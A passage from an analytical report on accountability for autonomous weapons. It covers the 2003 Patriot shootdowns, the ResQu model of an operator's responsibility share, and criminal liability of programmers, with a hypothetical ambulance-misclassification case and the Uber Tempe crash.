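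Commanders would have a duty to report and investigate the strike. *Command Responsibility* accepts that they might not be liable for a truly unforeseeable error, but argues that an error can be unforeseeable only once. A commander who kept using the drone without investigating could be criminally liable for the next strike. This gives commanders a strong reason to learn from accidents, but it does not help the first six victims. Investigators must also recognise when two errors have the same cause. If the drone misidentifies a family car in March and a minibus in May, the second error is foreseeable only if someone can explain the first. The article therefore argues that lawful use requires software that people can understand.

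The model has a more serious limit as a basis for criminal liability. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the doctrine of command responsibility will have to change for such weapons. A drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, and the operator in the scenario had not yet made a decision. There may therefore be no subordinate's crime for the planner to answer for, in which case prosecutors would have to show that the planner personally broke the law.

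Civilian developers also usually work outside the commander's authority, so the commander cannot discipline them or order them to correct the software. Command responsibility therefore cannot cover everyone involved in designing and using the weapon. It is more convincing as a demanding standard for what commanders should know and do before an attack.

### Three verdicts on the strike

Trabucco does not apply the three readings to her scenario, so the verdicts in the table are this report's own. They are based on the assumptions that the drone did not malfunction, that the planner set no minimum distance from houses, and that the operator had about eight seconds to decide. In one version of the scenario, the planner knew how reliable the drone was and that it would fire if the operator did not answer. In the other, the developers left this setting out of the manual, and the planner believed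 that the drone would wait.

The law judges an attack by the harm that people could expect when they decided on it, so the six deaths alone do not determine whether the strike was lawful. The test under the cumulative standard is whether everyone's restrictions together still allowed unlawful strikes. A rule that permitted strikes a few metres from houses while the operator was still in doubt almost certainly allowed them.

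The at-least-one standard is the only one whose overall result depends on what the planner knew. A planner who knowingly let the drone fire without an answer would meet this standard, because they understood the weapon and could be held accountable for the strike. The planner's knowledge helps decide whom to hold responsible, but it is a poor reason to call the strike well controlled.

| Reading | The planner knew the drone would fire without an answer | The planner thought the drone would wait |
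|---|---|---|
| Cumulative standard | Not met. The combined limits allowed a strike beside houses while the operator was in doubt. | Not met. The planner's mistake did not make the limits any tighter. |
| Separate standards | Not met. The developers may have done enough, but the planner's limits were too loose and the operator had too little time. | Not met. The developers failed to disclose the setting, and the operator had too little time. The planner also failed if a reasonable enquiry would have revealed the setting. |
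| At-least-one standard | Met. The planner understood the weapon and its likely effects, and could answer for them. | Probably not met. The developers knew the setting but not the area, and the planner knew the area but not the setting. A looser reading might accept the developers' general knowledge. |

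## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on operators who use automated aids

Trabucco's drone strike is invented, but operators have faced similar problems in real wars. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery uses a radar, a computer and interceptor missiles to defend an area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. British and American investigators reconstructed many of the decisions behind the shootdowns, including some made years before the war.

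*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the attack, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Only the automatic mode makes it an autonomous weapon. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode long before the 2003 war.

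### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the interceptor killed the pilot and the navigator. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

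The Tornado did not respond because its IFF equipment had a fault. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that the cockpit might not show such a failure. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the Patriot battery.

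The battery was working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated from headquarters, not that a computer chose targets. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken equipment if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

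The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A person made the final decision, as many definitions of human control require, but the crew had almost no information except what the computer gave them.

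### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone switched it to ready.

On 2 April this safeguard failed. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, found no ballistic missile there, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was flying back to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

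The official account differs a little. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that the command centre then ordered the launch. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted copy of a news story, quotes Central Command as writing that the centre ordered a battery "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining it. If the quotation is accurate, it fits Hawley's version, in which nobody gave an explicit order to fire.

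According to Central Command, the operators became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that false tracks could appear when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the two batteries' reports probably had the same cause. Under Australia's system of control, people could also be misled by reports that agree because they share a cause.

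After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each launch now needed specific permission, which takes too long to get to stop many ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

### Who controlled each cause

The British board listed the factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss. It did not assign them to people, so the last column below is an inference from how armed forces usually divide such work.

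| Cause | What the board found | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. Criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much narrower. | Developers, and the officials who approved the criteria |
| The aircraft's IFF | The equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. | The equipment's developers and maintenance staff |
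| The battery's IFF | The encrypted query worked, but the battery lacked the unencrypted codes. | Army staff who distributed the codes, and the battery |
| Communications | The crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. | Commanders who deployed the battery before its equipment arrived |
| Firing rules | The rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft. | Senior commanders |
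| Training | Crews practised against generic threats, with too little attention to Iraqi weapons and false alarms. | Army trainers |
| Time to decide | The crew had about a minute, and doctrine favoured firing early. | Authors of the doctrine, and developers of the displays |
| Routes and instructions | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions, and aircrew had misleading instructions about flying without IFF. | Air planners |

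The crew did not have sole control over any of these causes. They decided only whether to fire, and other people had determined nearly everything they knew when they made that decision.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a US advisory committee, examined the Patriot's performance in the whole war and judged the missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", that air-defence systems could not reliably share what they detected, and that a largely automatic way of operating was a poor match for this war. Such a design suits a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in 30 days.

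A hypothetical error rate shows why the ratio of flights to missiles matters. If the software mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that believed every alarm would be wrong more than four times out of five. The same software would work well against a salvo of 500 missiles with few friendly aircraft nearby. Whether the crews were right to trust the computer therefore depended on where and when the Army used it, and commanders and planners knew far more about that than the crews did.

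### Did anyone fail a standard of their own?

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command found the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement without negligence, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board also found that the crew had complied with their rules. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". On these findings, the shootdown looks like the earlier ferry example, in which each person did enough but harm still resulted.

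Ding, citing the analyst Paul Scharre, reports that operational tests before the war had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the problem or cover it in operator training. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support for a robust fix.

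An official who accepts a weapon with a known and potentially fatal flaw, and does not tell the people who will use it, fails any reasonable standard for that role. An assessor applying separate standards can therefore find a breach well before the crew saw anything on their screen, but would have more trouble identifying who was responsible. None of these inquiries publicly identifies an official who knew about the flaw, had the power to correct it and chose not to. Perhaps no one had the job of correcting it. If so, the failure was in how the Army divided the work, and an assessor who examined each person's conduct against their existing duties would have missed it.

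The tactical director in the second shootdown is the clearest candidate for individual blame. The Washington Post quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He is persuasive about the seconds after launch but less clearly right about the order itself, because a director can reasonably be expected to know whether their batteries will fire on their own. But the commanders who had made "ready" equivalent to "fire" shared in that mistake.

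In a chapter on civilian harm, Devitt (2022) distinguishes "bad apples", who commit crimes, from "cooked apples", good soldiers whose armed forces place them where they cannot decide well. The Patriot crews fit the second description. Devitt holds that people are blameworthy only if they understood their situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide, unless they caused their own ignorance. The crew that shot down the Tornado hardly understood its situation. Devitt also uses Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents and systemic harm, which results from an institution's rules, procedures and training. Crawford was writing about civilians, but a friendly-fire death that follows from a flaw already seen in tests is systemic harm too.

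The Patriot also shows that an organisation can hold the right knowledge and benefit little from it. The system's automatic mode came from Safeguard, which was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost any approaching object would be hostile. Hawley's early studies supported the view that this mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded the Patriot, it told units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came to rely on it. In the following years, the Army cut crews' experience and training. Hawley set out the dangers in a 1992 paper and urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training, without success. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

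Hawley understood the weapon but had no authority over its use, and the commanders with that authority lacked his understanding. On the strict reading of the Delft account, neither he nor they satisfy the at-least-one standard. On the looser reading, the commanders might satisfy it because the research was available to them, which put them "in a position to understand", but meeting the standard in this way would not have prevented the deaths of the three airmen.

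The result is clearest under the cumulative standard, by which the combined system failed. Shooting down one's own aircraft by mistake does not breach the duties to spare civilians, so the comparison here is between the attacks that the system permitted and those that the coalition wanted to permit, rather than the lawful ones. After everyone's restrictions, the permitted attacks still included one on a friendly aircraft that was descending towards its base with a broken transponder.

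### Accident, bad organisation or bad design?

Whether anyone fell short also depends on why such accidents happen, and Ding compares three explanations. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that failures are inevitable in systems that are very complex and leave little time between steps. If the theory is right about the Patriot, the accidents would have happened even if the crews, trainers and developers had all met high standards. The main decision left to judge would be whether to field the system at all.

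Research on "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic controllers and the deck crews of aircraft carriers, is more hopeful. These groups keep accidents rare through experience and constant wariness. On this view, the failure lay with the Army's units and their training. Hawley calls such shootdowns normal accidents, but also says that Patriot units did not meet the requirements of a high-reliability organisation in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

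Ding puts more weight on developers and procurement officials. The Patriot's main contractor, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, which fixes the requirements first and lets users try the system only near the end, when changing the design is expensive. Operators then had to cope with whatever the design could not handle. Ding accepts that the false track in the F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory, because interference between radars was relatively hard to foresee, but the Tornado case does not, because the confusion between aircraft and missiles had already appeared in tests.

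This seems right for the Tornado, with a caveat about who made the identification technology that performed badly. Ding says that Raytheon developed it, but the Defense Science Board does not name the maker in its public summary. This matters for a separate standard because a manufacturer should answer for its own equipment and not for a part that the government supplied.

Official inquiries may also miss problems in how officials bought and designed a system. Ding argues that military operators usually staff these inquiries and tend to avoid investigating those decisions. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The official report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system.

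The disagreement affects the remedy. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because the identification problems left operators too little time and information to overrule the computer. The views differ less than this suggests, because the Board wrote that its solution would require changes in software, displays and training. Developers and trainers would therefore have to act before operators could have the control it recommended.

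### Measuring an operator's contribution

The inquiries establish that the crews relied heavily on the computer, but not how heavily. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, offer a way to calculate this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They want to measure causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on outcomes, as distinct from the duties that come with a role.

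They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an action X can take several values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

An operator's action has an entropy of 1 bit if firing and holding are equally likely, and 0 if the operator always fires, because the action is then certain. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the action X once we know the automation's output Y.

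In its general form, the model concerns what the whole system does. The operator's share is the uncertainty about the system's output that remains after we know everything the automation measured, inferred and selected, divided by the total uncertainty about that output. If the operator has the final say, the operator's action determines the output, and the formula becomes

share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

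The share is 0 if the aid's advice is enough to predict the operator's action perfectly, and 1 if the advice does not help predict it.

Take a simplified case with invented numbers. An aid recommends "fire" and "hold" equally often, and the operator departs from each recommendation in the same proportion of cases, e. Both actions are then equally likely overall, so H(X) is 1 and the share is

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

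For an operator who departs from the advice 5 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.216 + 0.070, or about 0.29.

| How often the operator departs from the advice | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The share measures how much a person adds to the outcome beyond the automation, but not whether the addition is good. In the last two rows, someone who ignores the aid and tosses a coin scores 1, the highest possible share, and someone who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends scores 0.

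### When deferring is the sensible choice

Douer and Meyer then ask what share an ideal operator would have. They imagine a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, and a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how accurate the weapon is. The operator also has a separate source of information, such as a camera if the weapon uses radar. The weapon and the operator each have a "detection sensitivity", the distance between the average signals from targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations.

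If the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the ideal operator's share falls below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is roughly 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor. These results assume that the operator and the designers agree about how serious different mistakes are. If they disagree strongly, the operator has reason to trust the weapon less. In one calculation with a weapon three times as sensitive, such disagreement raises the share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

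Douer and Meyer conclude that demanding a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because a person may have the final say and contribute almost nothing, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. This does not mean regulators should require a minimum share for the operator. In the model, the operator's share rises as the automation gets worse, so a manufacturer could pass such a test by fitting a less accurate aid. A better standard for operators would be whether they had independent information and could use it.

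One of their results seems to conflict with the analysis of the drone strike. They find that an operator who must approve each attack may have the same share as one who can only veto it. But this calculation does not include time, and the difference between approval and veto matters most when time runs out, as it did for the drone's operator.

### What the number leaves out

If an operator's share is 0.29, the other 0.71 reflects the automation, and the model does not divide it among the developers who wrote the classification rules, the officials who accepted them and the commanders who deployed the weapon. Those people also influence the operator's share. The Army reduced its crews' contribution by training them to trust the computer, so a low share may result from somebody else's decision rather than the operator's laziness.

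Rare events also distort the share. Suppose an aid flags one track in 1,000 as a missile, and the operator blocks half of the resulting attacks and never fires at anything else. Most people would call this operator's role crucial. Yet the share is only about 0.16, because knowing that the aid did not flag the other 999 tracks removes most of the uncertainty about when the operator will fire, and entropy does not weight decisions by the lives that depend on them.

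The share also cannot be calculated for a single shot, because it is an average over many decisions. For single events, Douer and Meyer discuss an older measure that scores each person 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's action to decide the outcome. They think it has limited use in designing systems, but it suits the Tornado case well. The Patriot crew would score 1, since the aircraft would probably have survived if they had waited. Anyone who could have repaired the Tornado's IFF before the flight would also score 1, because the British board concluded that a reply would have prevented the engagement. Two people can each score 1, so the scores, like Seumas Miller's joint responsibility, do not divide up a fixed quantity of responsibility.

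The Vincennes is a counterexample to the idea that more human influence means better control. According to the official investigation, the ship's combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. The system's developers also contributed to this error. Ding describes how Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, had pushed in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare readings from different moments and calculate the change themselves during combat.

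### From the laboratory to a missile battery

Researchers could use the model in a straightforward experiment. Volunteers would classify tracks on a screen with aids of known accuracy, and researchers would record the advice and the action each time. They could then compare each volunteer's measured share with the ideal one. A share well below the ideal would usually point to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Douer and Meyer worry that people who contribute little will lose motivation or interfere too much, and that operators will blame themselves for outcomes they barely influenced. Researchers could test both concerns by also asking the volunteers how responsible they felt.

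Unlike an accident inquiry, an experiment of this kind can isolate the effect of one change, such as a different display. But its results are harder to apply to combat, because the Patriot crews saw very few real missiles among a great many friendly flights. If a laboratory task kept the ratio of flights to missiles in Iraq and allowed ten seconds for each track, a volunteer would work for more than twelve hours before seeing a real missile. Researchers can shorten the task by making targets more common, as Douer and Meyer do in their calculations, where one object in five is a target. But then they are no longer studying what a US general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

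The experiments also leave out fear. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was about to hit them, and no ethical experiment can reproduce that belief. Its absence could bias the results in either direction. Danger might make people more likely to accept the computer's answer, or it might make them check it more carefully than a volunteer with nothing at stake would. Volunteers also lack the months of drills and the pressure from superiors that taught Patriot crews to trust the system. They usually work alone, whereas the operators in the F/A-18 case reinforced one another's mistake. The model also assumes stable conditions, which are rare in war.

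Military tests with real crews avoid some of these problems but have others. The US General Accounting Office found that crews testing the type of combat system used on the Vincennes could predict roughly when and from where a simulated attack would come, and what kind it would be. For example, they could tell that an event was about to start when aircraft left the test area. Crews who know an attack is coming don't need the vigilance the test is supposed to measure.

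After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army changed its training so that Patriot crews practised situations like those in Iraq and learned to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred during tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. He attributes this partly to training that is still too short and to postings that end before operators become proficient. In his view, an untrained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic, whatever the official policy on human control requires.

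A similar case occurred at sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American fighters over the Red Sea within about a minute and hit one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation found the error entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. Inquiries like this one capture the fear, fatigue and confusion that laboratory experiments leave out, but they follow disasters. If a crew doubts the computer, waits thirty seconds and lets a friendly aircraft pass, there is usually no inquiry, so inquiries reveal much less about how often operators get it right.

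## Programmers in criminal law

A criminal court must decide whether a particular person is guilty, whereas an accident inquiry looks for causes and can blame an organisation. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), the legal scholar Marta Bo concludes that a programmer could be guilty when an autonomous weapon kills civilians or a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, if the death resulted from a risk that the programmer could foresee and had a duty to prevent. She considers only crimes that people commit with machines, because a machine has no state of mind and cannot be guilty.

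### What a prosecutor has to prove

A prosecutor has to prove that the accused did something the law forbids, that this conduct led to the attack or the deaths, and that the accused had a guilty mind.

For autonomous weapons, the most likely charge is attacking civilians, which courts have interpreted to include attacks that strike civilians and military targets indiscriminately. Under Additional Protocol I, the attack must cause death or serious injury. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), directing an attack against civilians is enough, even if the shot misses. A prosecutor therefore normally has less to prove about causation under the Rome Statute. Bo thinks this difference matters little for programmers, because other people and a machine always come between the code and either the attack or the death.

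The conduct must also be connected to an armed conflict. In a 2019 post on the blog Rethinking SLIC, Jindan-Karena Mann argued that programmers would probably escape liability on this ground alone, because they usually finish their work before the conflict begins. Bo replies that programmers may write or update software during a war, and that their control arguably continues as long as their decisions determine what the weapon does.

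Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that the required state of mind depends on which law the court applies. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Someone who does not want a result still intends it if they know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and ICC judges have interpreted this strictly. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only recklessness for attacks on civilians under the Protocol, meaning that the accused foresaw the possibility of harm and accepted it. Negligence, or failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, is generally not enough for a war crime under either approach.

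### Why causation is difficult

The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct. It works well when someone points a loaded gun at another person and pulls the trigger. It counts far too many people as causes when the weapon is autonomous, because the attack depended on each of the programmers, the company that made the camera, the officials who bought the weapon, the commander and the operator.

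Lawyers therefore use narrower tests, and Bo considers several from American and German law. Some depend on whether the result was foreseeable, or whether it was the kind of harm that made the conduct risky. Another depends on whether an event between the conduct and the harm happened by chance or because of what the accused did. If a self-driving car obeys every traffic rule and hits a pedestrian who has unexpectedly slipped into the road, the fall breaks the causal link between the programmer and the harm. For a weapon, an enemy's unanticipated change of tactics may break that link. A commander's decision is harder to classify, because programmers expect someone to deploy the weapon but may not know where or against whom.

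These tests make foreseeability part of causation, although it seems to belong with the guilty mind. Causation and the guilty mind are still separate elements. A programmer who could have foreseen an error but never thought of it may have caused the deaths in the legal sense, but was at most negligent and so did not commit a war crime.

### Which risks belong to a programmer

Bo proposes that programmers should be held responsible for the inherent, foreseeable risks of a weapon when they controlled its behaviour or effects. She limits this to risks that their own job required them to prevent, so that nobody is held responsible for a colleague's work. The table gives her provisional view of several sources of error, some of which she discusses mainly in relation to cars.

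| Source of the error | Could the programmer be responsible? |
|---|---|
| Badly designed recognition software | Yes, in principle |
| Wrong labels in the training data | No, if the programmer could not foresee the mistakes. Someone else may be. |
| A confusing display | Arguably not, because displays are not part of a programmer's job |
| Hacking, or an enemy who disguises a target | Only if the programmer could have foreseen the attack and protected the weapon against it |
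| Jammed or broken communications | Probably not |
| New enemy tactics that make the training data unreliable | Not if the change was hard to foresee |

Bo warns that "programmer" is a simplification. Developing a weapon also involves data labellers, component makers, other software developers and manufacturers, and it may be hard to tell which of them is responsible for a given error. She also uses the word loosely when she calls Uber the programmer of its self-driving system. A company cannot have a state of mind in the way a person can, so a prosecutor would have to find the employee who knew about the fault.

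Limiting responsibility to a person's own job is fair, but the limit depends on how a company divides its work. In Trabucco's account of the drone strike, developers design the operator's display, whereas Bo places displays outside a programmer's duties. Both can be right about different companies. But as with the Patriot's known flaw, correcting a failure between the software and the display may be nobody's job, in which case no employee would be responsible for it.

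Bo connects her proposal to the Delft account of control by translating its tracing condition into the ability to foresee risks. She then examines each programmer's risks in light of that programmer's duties, so her version is closer to separate standards than the Delft account is.

### A classifier that confuses ambulances with military trucks

Suppose four developers build the classifier for a weapon that attacks military vehicles. All four learn from tests that it sometimes mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, but a delivery date is close and they release the software without telling anyone. A commander sends the weapon to search a road, where it destroys a civilian ambulance and kills the crew and a patient.

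Releasing the software was an act, which helps the prosecution. A charge based only on the missing warning would concern an omission, which is criminal only if the law imposed a duty to act. Coco notes that weapons manufacturers do not typically owe a duty of care to users or potential victims. However, releasing software is not obviously "directing an attack", so the charge fits the Protocol better than the Rome Statute.

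Causation is the strongest part of the case. The deaths resulted from an error that the developers had seen in their tests and were responsible for correcting. The commander's later decision was not a chance event that broke the causal link, because the commander made it without information that the developers had withheld.

The developers did not want anyone to attack an ambulance, so their guilty mind depends on the legal standard. They were probably reckless, because they knew of the danger and accepted it when a warning would have cost almost nothing. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to show that they were virtually certain of the result. If the classifier mistakes 2 per cent of the ambulances it encounters, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in n encounters is

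1 − 0.98ⁿ

The probability of at least one attack on an ambulance is about 10 per cent for a mission with five encounters and 98 per cent for a war with 200. The developers could therefore be nearly certain that their software would eventually attack an ambulance, while a commander with the same information could not be nearly certain that it would do so during a single mission.

A court might reasonably reject this as proof of intent, because over a long war almost any widely used weapon is virtually certain to kill some civilians by mistake. If statistical certainty were enough, everyone who knowingly made artillery shells could be guilty of attacking civilians.

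Even if the developers were reckless, the court could not simply convict them as a team. Perhaps one of them ran the tests and argued for a warning, and another, who managed the project and knew the same facts, refused. ICC judges can convict several people of committing a crime jointly, but only if they shared a plan that was virtually certain to result in a crime, and each made an essential contribution with the required state of mind. Coco gives the example of an analyst who hides a weapon's false alarms, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike, who all intentionally work together. The four developers shared a plan to deliver on time, but that is not a plan to commit a crime.

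### Changing one fact at a time

Now suppose the developers clearly warn the commander, who sends the weapon along a road to a hospital anyway. Coco describes a similar case, in which a general ignores reports that a weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants and lets it operate alone in a city. He thinks the general could be guilty of committing the crime directly where recklessness is enough for a conviction. The same would apply to the commander. The developers would probably not be guilty, because the commander's free and informed decision came between their work and the deaths. But a warning would not excuse them if the classifier could hardly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Bo suggests that programmers may have a greater responsibility for such inherently indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can use lawfully against vehicles where civilians also drive.

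If the developers did not know about the fault, they were at most negligent, even if an ordinary test would have revealed it. A war crimes charge against them would probably fail, and the commander had no reason to suspect the fault either. This gives developers a bad incentive to skip tests, because a test could give them the knowledge needed to convict them. A court might be more severe with a team that suspected the fault and cancelled the test to avoid confirming it, because that team knew there was a risk.

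In the last version, the developers again know about the fault and say nothing, but the manual restricts the weapon to open country and the commander uses it in a town. Who is to blame depends on the reason for the restriction. If it was meant to keep the weapon away from ambulances and other civilian traffic, the commander's breach is a strong reason to blame the commander instead of the developers. If it was added because tall buildings interfere with navigation, the breach has little to do with the deaths, as the classifier would have made the same mistake on a country road. The developers also have a weaker defence if they knew that armed forces routinely ignored the restriction.

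The commander is not automatically guilty in this version either. Using a weapon beyond its limits is careless, but recklessness about civilians requires awareness of a danger to them. A commander who read that the weapon "may misidentify vehicles in towns" had that awareness, but one who read only warnings about navigation may not have.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving technology killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was allegedly streaming television on a mobile device, although she denied using it. Bo reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both Vasquez and Uber. According to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020), the board considered a failure by Vasquez to be the main cause.

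Prosecutors ended the criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019 and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

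Bo considers the case typical of a tendency to hold users, rather than programmers or developers, responsible for autonomous vehicles. Prosecutors might understandably prefer to charge the user. Vasquez had an obvious duty to watch the road, and any failure to do so came immediately before the crash. To convict a programmer, they would have had to identify one person's mistake in a system that many people built and show that this person should have foreseen a death. The board's view of the main cause also gave prosecutors a reason to concentrate on Vasquez, so the case does not show that they would never charge a programmer.

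Coco suggests that international law could lower its threshold for war crimes to include negligence, because developers who fail to test a weapon properly may only be negligent. The Arizona case suggests some caution about this reform. Arizona already had an offence based on negligence, and prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel. A lower threshold for war crimes might likewise lead to more prosecutions of operators, who are easier to identify, but not of developers. Bo recognises the risk to users, noting that automation bias may leave a supervising driver unable to take over in time and that a badly designed display could relieve the driver of criminal responsibility.

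### Helping someone else commit a crime

Bo considers only people who commit crimes themselves, alone or together, and leaves accomplices for separate analysis. A programmer might more plausibly be guilty of aiding and abetting, which means helping another person commit a crime. Coco explains that the help must make a substantial difference, but the helper need not have agreed a plan with the perpetrator or been near the crime. A programmer who finished the software years earlier on another continent could therefore qualify as an accomplice.

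The required state of mind is disputed. The Rome Statute refers to help given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which would exclude most developers because their purpose is to sell a working weapon. Under customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept as binding, knowing that one is helping with a crime may be enough.

Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* criticises the common assumption that purpose is the Rome Statute's only standard for accomplices. Article 25(3)(d) covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and knowing that the group intends to commit the crime can be enough. In Coco's view, this provision might apply to a technology supplier who maintains an AI system for a client knowing that the client means to use it for crimes.

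The ICC prosecutor's office has shown interest in such cases. On 3 December 2025 it published a policy on crimes committed or facilitated by cyber means, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), and GMA News reports that the office is ready to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators". The policy treats common-purpose liability as especially suitable for accomplices. Rethinking SLIC's *The easy way out* criticises the policy for giving no detailed examples of this and mentioning only military units that receive help from cyber operators. When the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) appeared in March 2025, nobody had yet litigated such crimes in detail before the ICC.

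Aiding and abetting also requires a crime by someone else. In the ambulance case, if the developers hide the fault, the commander acts innocently and commits no crime, so the developers have not aided one. If they disclose it and the commander recklessly attacks anyway, the commander may have committed a crime. Developers who learn of the attack and keep updating the weapon for the same commander could then become accomplices, at least where knowledge is enough for aiding and abetting. Concealing the fault thus protects the developers from this charge, even though it is worse than disclosing it. A prosecutor would have to charge developers who hid the fault with committing the crime themselves, which raises the difficulties about intent described above.

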